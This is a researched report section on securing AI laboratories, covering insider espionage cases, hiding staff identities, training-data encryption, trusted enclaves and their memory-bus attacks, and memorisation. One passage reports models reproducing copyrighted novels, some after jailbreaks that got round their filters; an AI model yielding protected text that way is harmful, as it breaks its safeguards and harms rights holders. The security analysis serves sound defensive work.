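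A rough calculation shows why the missing evidence matters. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power language models needed for a given level of performance. A secret recipe that halves it again is therefore worth roughly eight months of average progress. If compartments slow a laboratory's research by 10%, it loses 1.2 months of progress a year. To make up for this, the compartments would have to reduce the yearly chance of losing the recipe by 15 percentage points, or by five points if a thief would take three such recipes at once.

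The 10% is an invented figure, and nobody knows how likely a theft is or how much compartments reduce the risk. The calculation assumes that the recipe stays valuable, but competitors may discover some techniques independently within weeks, while others remain useful for years. The calculation also leaves out harm to the public, which could justify stricter protection for a technique that made dangerous abilities easier to develop. Methods of improving a finished model deserve particular attention because small groups can apply many of them to a freely available model without paying for a full training run.

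A laboratory can use different levels for different information. It can restrict its most valuable recipes to small groups and let staff discuss the rest freely, provided that someone keeps the access lists up to date and the internal assistant follows them. It has to decide on ISL4 and ISL5 much earlier, because secure buildings and staff clearance can take years to arrange. By the time they are ready, rivals may already know the recipe that prompted the decision, so the laboratory has to judge whether protecting its future discoveries will be worth the expense.

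## Insiders, recruitment and the concealment of staff identities

Compartments limit how much any one employee can give away, but an attacker may need only one employee in the right compartment. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the intelligence services' term "human intelligence" for getting secrets by influencing people instead of machines. The experts at their workshop consistently treated it as the most important category of threat to algorithmic insights. Only three of the study's 20 experts specialised in it, so the group was not simply favouring its own field.

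### How attackers reach employees

Phishing, in which a fake message or login page tricks someone into giving up a password, is probably the cheapest method. RAND lists it under stolen credentials because the attacker wants the employee's account, not the employee's knowledge. The methods RAND classes as human intelligence mostly need the employee's help, whether or not the employee realises it.

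Attackers can pay insiders for help, or look for one who already has a grievance or a cause. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for money, and Ana Montes, an American intelligence analyst who did so out of political conviction. Technology companies have had similar cases. Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, passed on private information about critics of the Saudi government for hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to prosecutors. A court sentenced him to 42 months in prison, as reported in *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, Mint's reprint of a Wall Street Journal article from October 2026.

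An attacker may persuade an employee to do something that seems trivial, such as sharing a dull internal document, then explain that it was a serious offence and threaten to report it unless the employee keeps cooperating. Attackers may also threaten an employee's relatives, or start a romantic relationship with a researcher to get long-term access to what the researcher knows.

A more patient intelligence service can train its own agent and help that person become a strong candidate for a sensitive job. This is expensive, but an agent who gets the job has legitimate access. A service that already has many trained agents can pick one with a suitable background, so the preparation may have begun long before anyone chose the target.

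Job offers can also draw people out of the company. A rival that hires a researcher gets whatever the researcher remembers, perhaps without either of them realising that some of it is a trade secret. Some departing employees also take documents. OpenAI and Apple have been in litigation over claims that poached employees brought confidential files to their new jobs, and xAI made a similar claim against an engineer who left for OpenAI.

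Intelligence officers use the term elicitation for drawing out secrets through casual conversation, and the employee may never learn that an attack took place. Someone at a conference might say that a new model must have used a particular training method, then wait for a researcher who knows better to correct the mistake. RAND considers AI researchers especially vulnerable because they are used to discussing their work openly and may not know which details are secret.

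### Linwei Ding's uploads from Google

In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, he took detailed designs for Google's AI chips and the systems built around them, along with software that combines thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training large models. The charges didn't involve model weights.

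Google had many of the usual safeguards, which the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) lists. It restricted the secret files to employees who needed them, required two-factor login, and logged transfers of data out of its network. Software compared where employees used their door badges with where they logged in, and alerted the security team if the locations didn't match. Ding had permission to read the files because he wrote software for the supercomputers.

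Between May 2022 and May 2023, Ding copied the contents of confidential files into Apple Notes on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded them to his personal Google Cloud account. The PDFs did not look like the original files, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Prosecutors counted more than 1,000 files in the indictment and more than 500 at trial. Even the higher figure averages about 20 files a week, which may not look unusual for an engineer.

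Within a month of the first upload, the head of a Chinese start-up wrote to Ding about a job as chief technology officer, at about $14,800 a month plus a bonus and shares. Ding later founded his own company in China. One of its documents described Google's computing platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He did not tell Google about either company.

Google noticed only when Ding uploaded more files, to a different personal account, during a trip to China in December 2023. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work and had no plans to leave. He also signed a statement that he had deleted every copy of Google's information. According to the Justice Department's account of the trial, he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December. The download would have come after he signed the statement.

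On about 29 December, Google's investigators learned that Ding had presented himself to investors in Beijing as a chief executive. They then searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, 19 months after the first one. He had a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January. Security camera footage showed that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge on three days in December to make it look as if he was in the office.

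Google could have found most of this three weeks earlier if it had searched his full history when it caught the December uploads, because the evidence was already in the logs. Instead, investigators relied too much on his explanation. The badge records were misleading because they showed only the badge's location, which was not always its owner's.

In August 2026, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out former Google engineer Ding's convictions on seven counts of economic espionage because prosecutors hadn't shown that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). His convictions on seven theft counts stand. In an earlier order, Chhabria had found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and his own company, as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer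 Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison and two years of supervised release, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

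In his August ruling, Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. It still went undetected for 19 months at a company with Google's resources, which suggests that a well-planned theft might never be discovered.

### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

On 13 October 2026, federal prosecutors unsealed a complaint accusing Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, of hiding an audio recorder in a conference room that executives used. No court has convicted him. His lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" and stressed that the only charge is illegal recording, not theft of trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent.

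OpenAI staff found the recorder on 30 September. Somebody had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into a USB port behind a television. The room had no camera, but nearby cameras had filmed Alfozan close to the room about six times that month, although he had no permission to use it. OpenAI then installed a camera in the room, which filmed him going in and looking behind the television, according to the complaint as described in AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*. Prosecutors also say he left a bag containing his identity card and another recorder elsewhere in the building.

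Investigators think Alfozan installed the listening device around 28 September, after using an internal tool to look up room capacities, calendars and executives' locations, according to *FBI Arrests OpenAI Engineer Over a Hidden Listening Device* (2026) in PJ Media, an opinion outlet that quotes the Justice Department at length. It is not publicly known whether the device recorded anything useful or whether anyone else was involved. OpenAI dismissed Alfozan and said it had no sign that he had improperly taken weights, source code or customer data.

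Prosecutors later told the court that a member of the Saudi royal family had repeatedly tried to recruit Alfozan for an AI project in Saudi Arabia. They also said he was arrested three days before he was due to fly to Riyadh on a one-way ticket he had bought. They have not settled on a motive, but suggested that he may have wanted to help his own business prospects, a foreign government or both. The defence answered that he was about to have an interview for US citizenship. On 19 October a judge ordered him held without bail as a flight risk, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. Combs (2026) reported on 25 November, in *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*, that he had since left custody.

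If investigators have the dates right, OpenAI found the recorder within about two days. The American embassy in Moscow took seven years to find a listening device hidden in a carved wooden seal, a gift from the Soviet Union in 1945. Physical searches can catch a spy whose computer use looks normal. But the alleged scheme also shows why compartments in software aren't enough, since people who can open very few files may still be able to walk into a room where others discuss the rest.

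### Measures from hiring to departure

Screening new employees can expose a false work history or an undisclosed business, but it is much less useful against someone whose loyalties or circumstances change later. Ding had worked at Google for three years before his first upload, and Hanssen and Montes both held jobs that required government vetting. Aviv Nahum, who runs a company that detects insider threats, told the Wall Street Journal that employers tend to check people's identity and then trust what they do. Nahum has a commercial interest in this claim, but the Google case supports it.

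OpenAI's training includes a scenario in which a spy takes a child to a playground, befriends an employee who is also a parent, and gradually starts asking about work. The company also warns staff about bribes, seduction and eavesdroppers in cafés. It tells them to use privacy screens on public transport and to wipe whiteboards in case someone has recruited the cleaners. Anthropic and Google have given similar warnings.

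Nobody has published evidence that this training works against spies, and the evidence on phishing training is discouraging. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, sent simulated phishing messages to more than 19,000 hospital employees over eight months. Their results, published in 2025, showed that the failure rate among trained staff was less than two percentage points lower than among untrained staff. The hardware security keys described earlier are a better defence against phishing. Training is still worth trying for approaches made in person, such as a conversation at a playground, because no equivalent device protects against them.

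Monitoring software flags unusual behaviour, such as a sudden rise in downloads or access at odd hours. Thieves are rare, so most of the people it flags will be honest. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, five of whom are thieves, and its software flags 80% of thieves and 1% of honest employees each year. It will flag four thieves and about 50 honest people, so about 12 in 13 of the people flagged will be innocent. These rates are invented, and laboratories don't publish real ones.

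The company can reduce false alarms by requiring several warning signs before it investigates. For Ding, these might have included converted files, uploads to a personal account and long trips abroad. But requiring more signs also lets careful thieves avoid investigation. RAND suggests compulsory holidays and rotating duties at its fourth level of insider security, so that a colleague who takes over someone's work may notice what the software missed.

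Complete monitoring of employees isn't realistic. Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) quotes Brandon Pugh, a policy specialist at the R Street Institute, as saying that insider theft is hard to catch without constant camera surveillance of employees or checks whenever they leave the building.

Travel rules are meant to keep employees and their devices away from places where a foreign state can search, pressure or detain them. Google automatically limits network access from countries such as China, Iran and North Korea. The limits didn't stop Ding from uploading files during his trip in December 2023, but Google detected the uploads.

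Chinese authorities have similar worries. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, fearing that they might reveal confidential information or that American authorities might detain them. The Information reported soon afterwards that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. Both reports relied on unnamed sources. Holding a researcher's passport can prevent recruitment abroad, but it does not prevent online contact and may make the researcher more eager to leave for good.

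Ding's method of copying the contents into a new file might remove the hidden markers that RAND suggests for identifying a leaker, but small differences in the contents would survive. If a training recipe has ten details that can each take either of two harmless forms, the company can make 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different versions, enough to give every member of a large team a unique one. However, two recipients who compare their copies can find and remove the details that differ. The changes also have to be harmless, or the company's researchers will run experiments with the wrong settings.

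When someone resigns, the company should recover their devices, end their access and remind them what they may not share. Reviewing the person's recent file transfers also helps, because they may have started copying files before they gave notice. Google's experience suggests that a company should begin this review when it receives a signed promise of deletion, rather than rely on the promise. Companies can't recover what people remember, and California law prevents most employers from banning former staff from joining a competitor.

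### What an author list reveals

An attacker has to identify an employee before approaching them. MITRE's advice to withhold researchers' names, department structures and locations, described earlier as a way to hide methods, may therefore also hinder attempts to recruit or impersonate staff.

An attacker can use an author list to work out roughly who knows what. If several authors previously wrote papers about one way of making models cheaper to train, the new model may well use it. Job descriptions narrow the search further. The GPT-4 technical report omitted the model's architecture and training data but named the people who led work on both, so an attacker could start with those most likely to know the missing details.

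Comparing successive contributor lists shows who has left. DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model identifies departed staff directly by putting an asterisk next to their names. Former employees are attractive targets because they no longer attend security training or use monitored computers.

Attackers can use a company's department structure for phishing, because a message is more convincing when it appears to come from the recipient's real manager and mentions a real project. If they also know where staff are located, they can work out which cafés and trains to visit.

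Companies can publish under the organisation's name alone, or list contributors alphabetically without their roles, but a determined attacker can still find staff through their earlier papers, patents that name them as inventors, and social media posts about new jobs. Combs, for example, used Alfozan's LinkedIn profile to report that Alfozan had joined OpenAI in 2025 and had previously worked at Meta.

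Staff identities are even harder to conceal at conferences, where researchers wear name badges and expect strangers to ask about their work. Concealing a whole team is especially difficult. If each of 30 members independently has a 90% chance of leaving no public trace, the chance that none of them leaves one is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, and an attacker may need to find only one member.

The same information can also leak from inside. Records like the salary information and job offers that Cathedral Systems accessed at Anthropic could give an attacker a more current list of staff than any paper. Hiding names from the public therefore gains a company very little if its personnel records are poorly protected.

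Mint reports that OpenAI also tells employees not to wear its logo outside the office. It describes this rule only at OpenAI, although some later accounts of the warnings may give the impression that it applies across the industry. Hiding the logo makes sense as a defense against someone who sits in a café near the office and listens for anyone of interest, but it doesn't protect an employee from an intelligence service that already has their name and photograph.

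Concealment is most useful for details that aren't already public, especially who works on which unreleased project. Someone can put "researcher at OpenAI" on a professional profile without naming the project. This does the researcher little harm and withholds the detail an attacker would find hardest to guess.

### Objections from researchers and staff

Researchers build careers on published work, and a gap of several years can make it harder to get a university post or prove their ability to another employer. A laboratory that hides its authors may therefore struggle to recruit. NDTV reported that OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep a relatively open research culture partly to attract staff. Companies can reduce this problem by naming authors without their roles, or by crediting them after a delay. High salaries also compensate some people for lost recognition, but those who care most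 about public science may still go elsewhere.

Concealing employees' identities also makes it harder for competitors to recruit them, a commercial benefit that companies may be less willing to mention. Researchers who lose outside job offers as a result may reasonably suspect that the policy serves their employer more than it protects them.

Security measures can also turn into suspicion of foreign-born staff. Some Trump administration officials regard the employment of Chinese nationals by AI companies as a security weakness, although China supplies much of the world's best AI talent. The Justice Department ended its China Initiative, an earlier campaign with a similar emphasis, in 2022 after several cases against academics collapsed and critics accused the program of encouraging bias. In a later survey, many scientists of Chinese descent in the United States said fear of investigation had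 made them consider leaving.

Those who favour closer scrutiny reply that some governments put pressure on citizens abroad, including through relatives at home. The risk is real, but nationality is a poor predictor of who will give in to such pressure. Hanssen and Montes were American citizens. Ding is a Chinese national with companies in China, but the court found insufficient evidence that he meant to help the Chinese government. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* similarly distinguishes a commercial recipient in China from the Chinese state.

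A company can apply the same rules to everyone with access to a given secret, and look for conduct such as unexplained transfers or undeclared outside jobs. It can also give employees a safe way to report threats and recruitment attempts. An employee who expects to lose a job or visa for reporting a threat against a parent has a strong reason to keep quiet, which gives the blackmailer more power.

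Intrusive monitoring raises a similar problem. At its fourth level, RAND wants staff to report certain relationships, get approval for social media posts and work remotely only from approved places. These rules intrude on private life, and staff who feel distrusted may become less loyal. Google took 19 months to uncover Ding's uploads even though it already had the relevant records, so the case is a better argument for following up alerts properly than for collecting more information about employees' lives.

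Monitoring and marked documents can also identify an employee who takes a safety concern to a regulator or a journalist. OpenAI added to this worry in 2024 when it dismissed two researchers over alleged leaks. RAND includes protection for whistleblowers at its second level, before most of the surveillance begins. For that protection to be credible, the team that investigates leaks shouldn't be able to search the reporting channel, and someone outside that team should approve any investigation of an employee who has used it.

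## Encrypting training data

Encryption helps protect training data from people not covered by staff vetting and monitoring, such as a thief with a stolen backup disk or an administrator at the cloud provider that runs the servers. It turns readable data (plaintext) into ciphertext, which is useless without the key, so the owner can focus on guarding a 32-byte key instead of terabytes of files. Training data is harder to protect this way than an archive, because a training program has to read every record, usually several times.

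### One record from collection to gradient update

Suppose a company is training a classifier to find pneumonia in chest X-rays, and a hospital sends it a labeled image. The hospital's computer and the company's server first use TLS, the protocol that protects ordinary websites, to agree on a temporary key. Someone who taps the network sees only ciphertext and learns little more than how much data is moving and when. The server at the end of the connection can read the image, and it may not belong to the company, because many companies pay an outside service to receive and decrypt their internet traffic.

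The company typically encrypts stored data using two layers of keys. Software generates a random data key, encrypts a file of images with it, and sends the data key to a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that holds a master key. The module encrypts ("wraps") the data key with the master key and sends it back. The software stores the wrapped key next to the file and erases the unwrapped copy. To read the file later, a program must send the wrapped key to the module for unwrapping, and the master key never leaves the device.

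The two layers of keys save work. If the company has 10 terabytes of images in 10,000 files, each with its own 32-byte data key, it can replace the master key by rewrapping 320 kilobytes of data keys. It can also delete a file by destroying its data key, which makes even forgotten backups of the file unreadable. The module can log every request, so a program that suddenly unwraps thousands of keys is easy to notice. But if an intruder has already copied a data key, replacing the master key doesn't protect that file, and the company has to encrypt it again with a new data key.

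When training starts, the program decrypts the image into memory, converts it to a grid of numbers, and copies the grid to a GPU, the chip that does most of the calculation. The GPU runs the numbers through the model, compares the output with the label, and calculates gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. The program averages the gradients over a batch of images and adjusts the weights. On an ordinary machine, the image is readable throughout this stage.

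Even the gradients can give the image away. In *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019), Zhu, Liu and Han reconstructed training images from them.

| Stage | Form of the image | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Upload | Encrypted with a temporary key | The hospital and whoever runs the server at the end of the connection |
| Storage | Encrypted with a wrapped data key | Anyone whose account can get the data key unwrapped |
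| Training on an ordinary machine | Plaintext in memory | The training program, the operating system, the software that divides the machine between customers, their administrators, and anyone who can attach equipment to the memory |
| Training in a trusted execution environment | Plaintext inside the chips, ciphertext in main memory | The approved program, if the hardware works as intended |
| Finished model | Possible traces in the weights | Perhaps anyone who can query the model |

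The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from American, Australian, New Zealand and British agencies, recommends encrypting data in storage, in transit and during processing. It calls AES with 256-bit keys the de facto industry standard and recommends storage devices that meet FIPS 140-3, an American standard for encryption hardware and software. It also advises organisations to generally give an AI system's output the same classification as its input. The intended readers include defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, according to CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025).

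### How a trusted execution environment earns the key

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a hardware-isolated area that keeps data encrypted in memory and lets users verify what code it runs. A hospital can use one to process its images on a machine whose owner it doesn't trust.

As the training program loads, the processor calculates a hash of it, called a measurement. This is a short number that would almost certainly be different if anyone had changed even one character of the code. The processor signs the measurement with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer, producing a signed statement called an attestation. The hospital checks the signature and compares the measurement with that of the program it reviewed. The hospital also includes a fresh random number in its request so that nobody can replay an old attestation.

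The hospital releases its decryption key only after these checks, over a connection that ends inside the enclave. The program can then decrypt the image. The processor encrypts any part of the image that it moves to main memory, using a key that stays on the chip, so the operating system and its administrators can read only ciphertext there.

Attestation proves which program is running, but not that the program is harmless. If the approved code writes every image to a public log, the enclave will still run it. The hospital therefore has to inspect the program or trust someone else to do so.

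### CalTrain

*Reaching Data Confidentiality and Model Accountability on the CalTrain* (Gu, Jamjoom and colleagues, 2018) describes an early system of this kind, built by a group mostly at IBM, that lets several organisations that don't trust one another train a shared model. Each organisation encrypts its data with its own key, uploads the result, and gives the key to an enclave after attestation. The enclave rejects data that fails an authenticity check, which stops outsiders from adding records. It also has to rotate and crop the images itself, because this can't be done while they are encrypted.

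The enclaves of the time had only 128 megabytes of protected memory and couldn't use GPUs, so CalTrain kept only the first layers of the neural network in the enclave and ran the rest outside. The numbers passed between the two parts might still reveal the training images. In a test with an 18-layer network and small colour photographs, some outputs of the first three layers revealed the content of the images, but those from the fourth layer onwards did not. CalTrain therefore recommended enclosing four layers, which slowed training by about 8%. The slowdown ranged from 6% to 22%, depending on how much of the network was inside the enclave, and the model's accuracy was about the same as without protection.

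These figures make the prototype look better than it was. The test machine had an ordinary desktop processor and the paper mentions no GPU, so the baseline was probably already slow. The prototype also skipped attestation because of a licensing problem and ran as if it had succeeded. Participants sent their labels unencrypted, and in the hospital's case the label "pneumonia" may be more sensitive than the image.

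### Training on confidential GPUs

Nvidia's newer data centre GPUs can extend the enclave beyond the main processor. The processor runs a protected virtual machine, the GPU runs in a confidential mode, and the hardware encrypts traffic between them. The GPU's memory sits in the same package as the chip, where the designers assume an attacker can't reach it. Customers can rent such machines. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites Google Cloud's version, for example.

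The main overhead comes from communication between GPUs. When several GPUs train one model on different data, they combine their gradients at every step by passing pieces around a ring. Each GPU must decrypt what it receives and encrypt what it sends. For n GPUs, one exchange takes 4 × (n − 1) cryptographic operations per GPU, or 12 for four GPUs. The largest version of GPT-2 needs 142 exchanges per training step, so with four GPUs, each GPU performs 1,704 operations per step.

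Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, found that this made training on four GPUs 8.7 times slower on average, and almost 42 times slower for that version of GPT-2. Sending gradients in fewer, larger bundles cut the GPT-2 slowdown to about three times. They had to imitate the encryption in software because Nvidia hadn't released drivers for protected training on several GPUs. The imitation matched a real GPU fairly well, but the test used only one GPU, so no gradients travelled between chips. They also trained GPT-2 on one example per GPU at a time, so there was little computation relative to communication.

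Measurements on real hardware are far more encouraging. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared training runs on eight B200s, a more recent GPU, that differed only in whether protection was on. With a 41-billion-parameter model and 16-bit numbers, protection lengthened a training step by 13%, from 13.95 to 15.8 seconds. A model of similar size that uses only some of its parameters for each token slowed by 11%. With 8-bit numbers, which many developers use to save time, the slowdown was 24%. All of the slowdown came from encrypting the traffic between GPUs, and the calculations on the GPU itself were no slower.

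A slowdown of 10% to 13% would add three or four days to a month-long training run, which many owners of medical or financial data would accept. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in reporting small slowdowns, though they also report slowdowns of 30% to 40% for answering queries when the software was badly configured, compared with 1% to 3% when it was configured well. They did not test whether the protection works, and they measured the slowdown on only one machine. The largest models train on thousands of GPUs across many machines, and confidential mode blocks the usual shortcut for moving data between a GPU and the network, so the slowdown at that scale is unknown and could be much larger.

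### Three attacks on the memory

In the autumn of 2025, two groups of researchers published three attacks showing that someone with physical access to a server may be able to defeat its enclave. Each attack used an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and a memory module.

The attacks exploit the way server chips encrypt memory. To encrypt hundreds of gigabytes quickly, the chips always turn the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext. An attacker who can't decrypt a value can still recognise it the next time it appears there. Suppose a program signs a message by working through its secret key four bits at a time, reading one of 16 numbers from a table for each group of bits. An attacker who has recorded the ciphertext of all 16 numbers can see which one the processor fetches and so learn four bits of the key. Recovering a 256-bit key takes 64 such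 observations.

Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue used this method in WireTap, on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. In Battering RAM, a team from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham instead interfered with the signals so that an address the attacker was allowed to use led to protected memory, which they could then read and change. KU Leuven puts the cost of the board at less than 50 euros. According to Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025), the equipment for the two attacks cost from $50 to $1,000.

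The WireTap team then extended its method to current servers with DDR5 memory. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe extracting an Intel processor's attestation key from a machine that Intel's checks rated as fully trusted. With that key they could forge attestations for programs running with no protection. They also passed off an Nvidia attestation from another computer as their own. The hospital in the example would check the signature, find nothing wrong and send its decryption key to a machine where the operator could read everything. The operator wouldn't have to attack that machine, because a key taken from one processor can sign forgeries on any other.

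Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) points out that an attacker also needs control of the server's operating system. A dishonest operator already has that control. The equipment costs less than $1,000, which is within the budget of RAND's lowest grade of attacker. Getting into a guarded data centre is harder, so the most plausible attackers are maintenance staff, the data centre's owner, or a government that can compel either.

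Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) both exclude physical attacks from the protections the companies promise, and AMD plans no fix. Intel offers an integrity check on recent processors that gives some extra protection against Battering RAM's method, but it has told Chuang and colleagues that no software update can change how existing chips encrypt memory. Customers can instead require proof that a processor is in a secure building, or accept attestations only from processors they know are in one.

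Those measures require some of the trust in operators that enclaves were supposed to make unnecessary. An enclave is still a good defence against a remote intruder or another customer on the same machine, but a poor one against a cloud provider that has decided to cheat. Side channels, such as a program's timing or pattern of memory use, are another weakness, and Lee and colleagues note that Nvidia's threat model excludes them.

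### Calculating without decrypting

Secure multi-party computation avoids the need to trust any single machine. It splits each secret number among several parties, who compute on their pieces. In additive secret sharing, the pieces are random numbers that add up to the secret.

Suppose two hospitals want to add the numbers 12 and 30 without revealing them. They use three servers and keep only the last two digits of every result, so 112 counts as 12.

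| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Total | Last two digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of 12 | 45 | 80 | 87 | 212 | 12 |
| Shares of 30 | 61 | 9 | 60 | 130 | 30 |
| Each server's sum | 6 | 89 | 47 | 142 | 42 |

Each server adds its own two shares, and the three sums combine to give 42. If servers 1 and 2 pool their shares of 12, they have 45 and 80, but the third share could be anything from 0 to 99. The secret could therefore also be any of those values, and recovering it requires the shares from all three servers.

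Multiplication is harder because the product of the two secrets includes terms such as 45 × 9, where server 1 holds one factor and server 2 the other. For every multiplication of two secrets, the servers must exchange messages, disguised with random numbers they prepared beforehand. Steps such as checking whether a number is above zero, which neural networks do constantly, take several rounds of messages. Training a model involves an enormous number of both kinds of operation.

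Homomorphic encryption needs only one server. The hospital encrypts its data so that the server can add and multiply ciphertexts without the key. When the hospital decrypts the result, it gets the same answer, or nearly the same answer, as it would if the server had worked on plaintext. Each operation adds a little noise to the ciphertext, and the server has to reduce this noise from time to time with a slow procedure called bootstrapping, or the result becomes unreadable.

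Published results show how slow training is with both methods. *Secure Quantized Training for Deep Learning* (Keller and Sun, 2022) reports using multi-party computation to train a four-layer network to recognise handwritten digits. The network reached 99.2% accuracy in 3.5 hours, whereas an ordinary computer trains such a network in minutes. *Piranha* (Watson, Wagh and Popa, 2022) needed a little over a day on GPUs to train VGG, an image classifier designed in 2014. *HETAL* (2023), which uses homomorphic encryption, took less than an hour on five standard datasets, but it trained only the last part of a model that someone else had already trained on unencrypted data.

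These systems are a few years old and have faster successors, but training a large language model this way still isn't feasible. The extra 13% overhead for confidential GPUs is tiny by comparison. NSA and its partners recommend multi-party computation when several organisations train a model together, but warn that such techniques may require too much computing to be practical. A day of computing may be acceptable for a few hospitals that want to train a small model and legally can't share records.

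### InstaHide

Formal methods require a lot of computation, which makes faster substitutes tempting. Huang, Song and colleagues proposed InstaHide in 2020 to hide images while still letting a company train on them directly. It was meant to cause hardly any slowdown and only a small loss of accuracy. InstaHide mixed each private image with several others in random proportions, then reversed the sign of randomly chosen pixels. Its designers described this as encryption and published 5,000 scrambled images, made from 100 private ones, as a challenge.

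Carlini, Deng and colleagues described how they recovered recognisable versions of the private images in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?* (2020). The sign changes were the easiest part to undo. A mixed pixel of 0.3 might become −0.3, but its absolute value is still 0.3, so the attackers dropped all the signs. They then trained a neural network to judge whether two scrambled images contained the same private original, sorted the images into groups, and solved for the original that best fit each group. Every private image appeared in many mixtures, and each mixture gave them another equation.

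The InstaHide paper's argument that an attacker would have to try an impractical number of combinations holds only if the attacker has no better method. A conventional cipher must meet a stricter test, in which an attacker picks two images, receives the encryption of one, and must be unable to tell which it is. InstaHide could hardly pass this test, because a model has to learn from the scrambled images without a key, so they must still contain much of what was in the originals. Carlini and colleagues proved that any scheme of this type has the same difficulty. A company that buys a product for training on "encrypted" data should therefore ask what an attacker cannot learn, and under what assumptions.

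### When the storage system decrypts for the wrong person

Even when encryption is sound, a system will decrypt data for anyone it accepts as authorised. Microsoft's cloud automatically encrypts everything its customers store, but when the company's own AI researchers exposed 38 terabytes through a public link, the service decrypted each file for anyone who used the link. If the researchers had encrypted the private files before uploading them and kept the key elsewhere, strangers could have downloaded them only as ciphertext.

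In 2020, Clearview AI's exposed source code contained the keys to its video storage, so stronger encryption would not have protected the videos. Keys belong in a dedicated service that issues temporary credentials to programs, and the approval rules described earlier for model weights can apply to the most sensitive keys. Anyone could query DeepSeek's open database, so encrypting its disks would have protected users' conversations only if someone had stolen the hardware.

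All three cases involved ordinary configuration mistakes, which a company using confidential GPUs can still make. Checking who can get each key unwrapped costs much less than confidential GPUs and would probably prevent more leaks.

### Text that comes back out of the model

A finished model may still contain some of its training data when it leaves the enclave. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues measured this in *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (2025). They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. For Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, that probability was at least one half for passages covering 42% of the first Harry Potter novel. A probability of one half over 50 tokens requires an average of about 98.6% for each correct token, which is very unlikely unless the model has memorised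 the passage. Most models had not memorised most of the books tested.

Commercial models have filters meant to stop them from reproducing their training data, but the filters don't always work. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues asked four services to continue the same novel. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced 77% and 70% of it nearly word for word without any trick to get round their safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 96% after a jailbreak. GPT-4.1 took longer to jailbreak and stopped after 4%.

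Models memorise repeated text far more readily than text they have seen once. A famous novel such as Harry Potter appears in many copies across the web, so a model is much more likely to memorise it than one patient's record, though it could still memorise the record. Removing duplicates from the data reduces this risk. The NSA and its partners also recommend removing them, but because duplicates make models less accurate on new data.

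Differential privacy is the remedy aimed directly at this leak. It limits how much any one record can influence the model. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except for one record. Training is differentially private if, for every set S of possible models,

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. If ε is 0, the record makes essentially no difference. If ε is 2, it can make an outcome at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from a tiny allowance δ.

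The usual method changes the gradient step. The program calculates a separate gradient for each record and shortens any that are longer than a fixed limit. With a limit of 1, a gradient of (4, 3), whose length is 5, becomes (0.8, 0.6). The program then adds up the shortened gradients, adds random noise, and updates the weights. No record can contribute more than the limit to the sum, and the noise hides whether a particular record contributed.

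Differential privacy reduces accuracy and requires more computing power. Google's VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters released in September 2025, has a privacy guarantee of ε = 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, and Google's tests detected no memorisation. But Google found its ability comparable to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. The guarantee also covers only single sequences, so the model can still reveal a fact that appears in hundreds of documents. Differential privacy does not protect the stored files, which still need encryption.

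### Checking what goes in

Encryption preserves whatever the hospital supplies, including mistakes and sabotage. If someone changes an X-ray's label before the upload, the enclave decrypts the wrong label, confirms that nobody altered it in transit, and trains on it. As earlier sections described, poisoners may need very little knowledge of the model, so the owner has to check the data as well as encrypt it.

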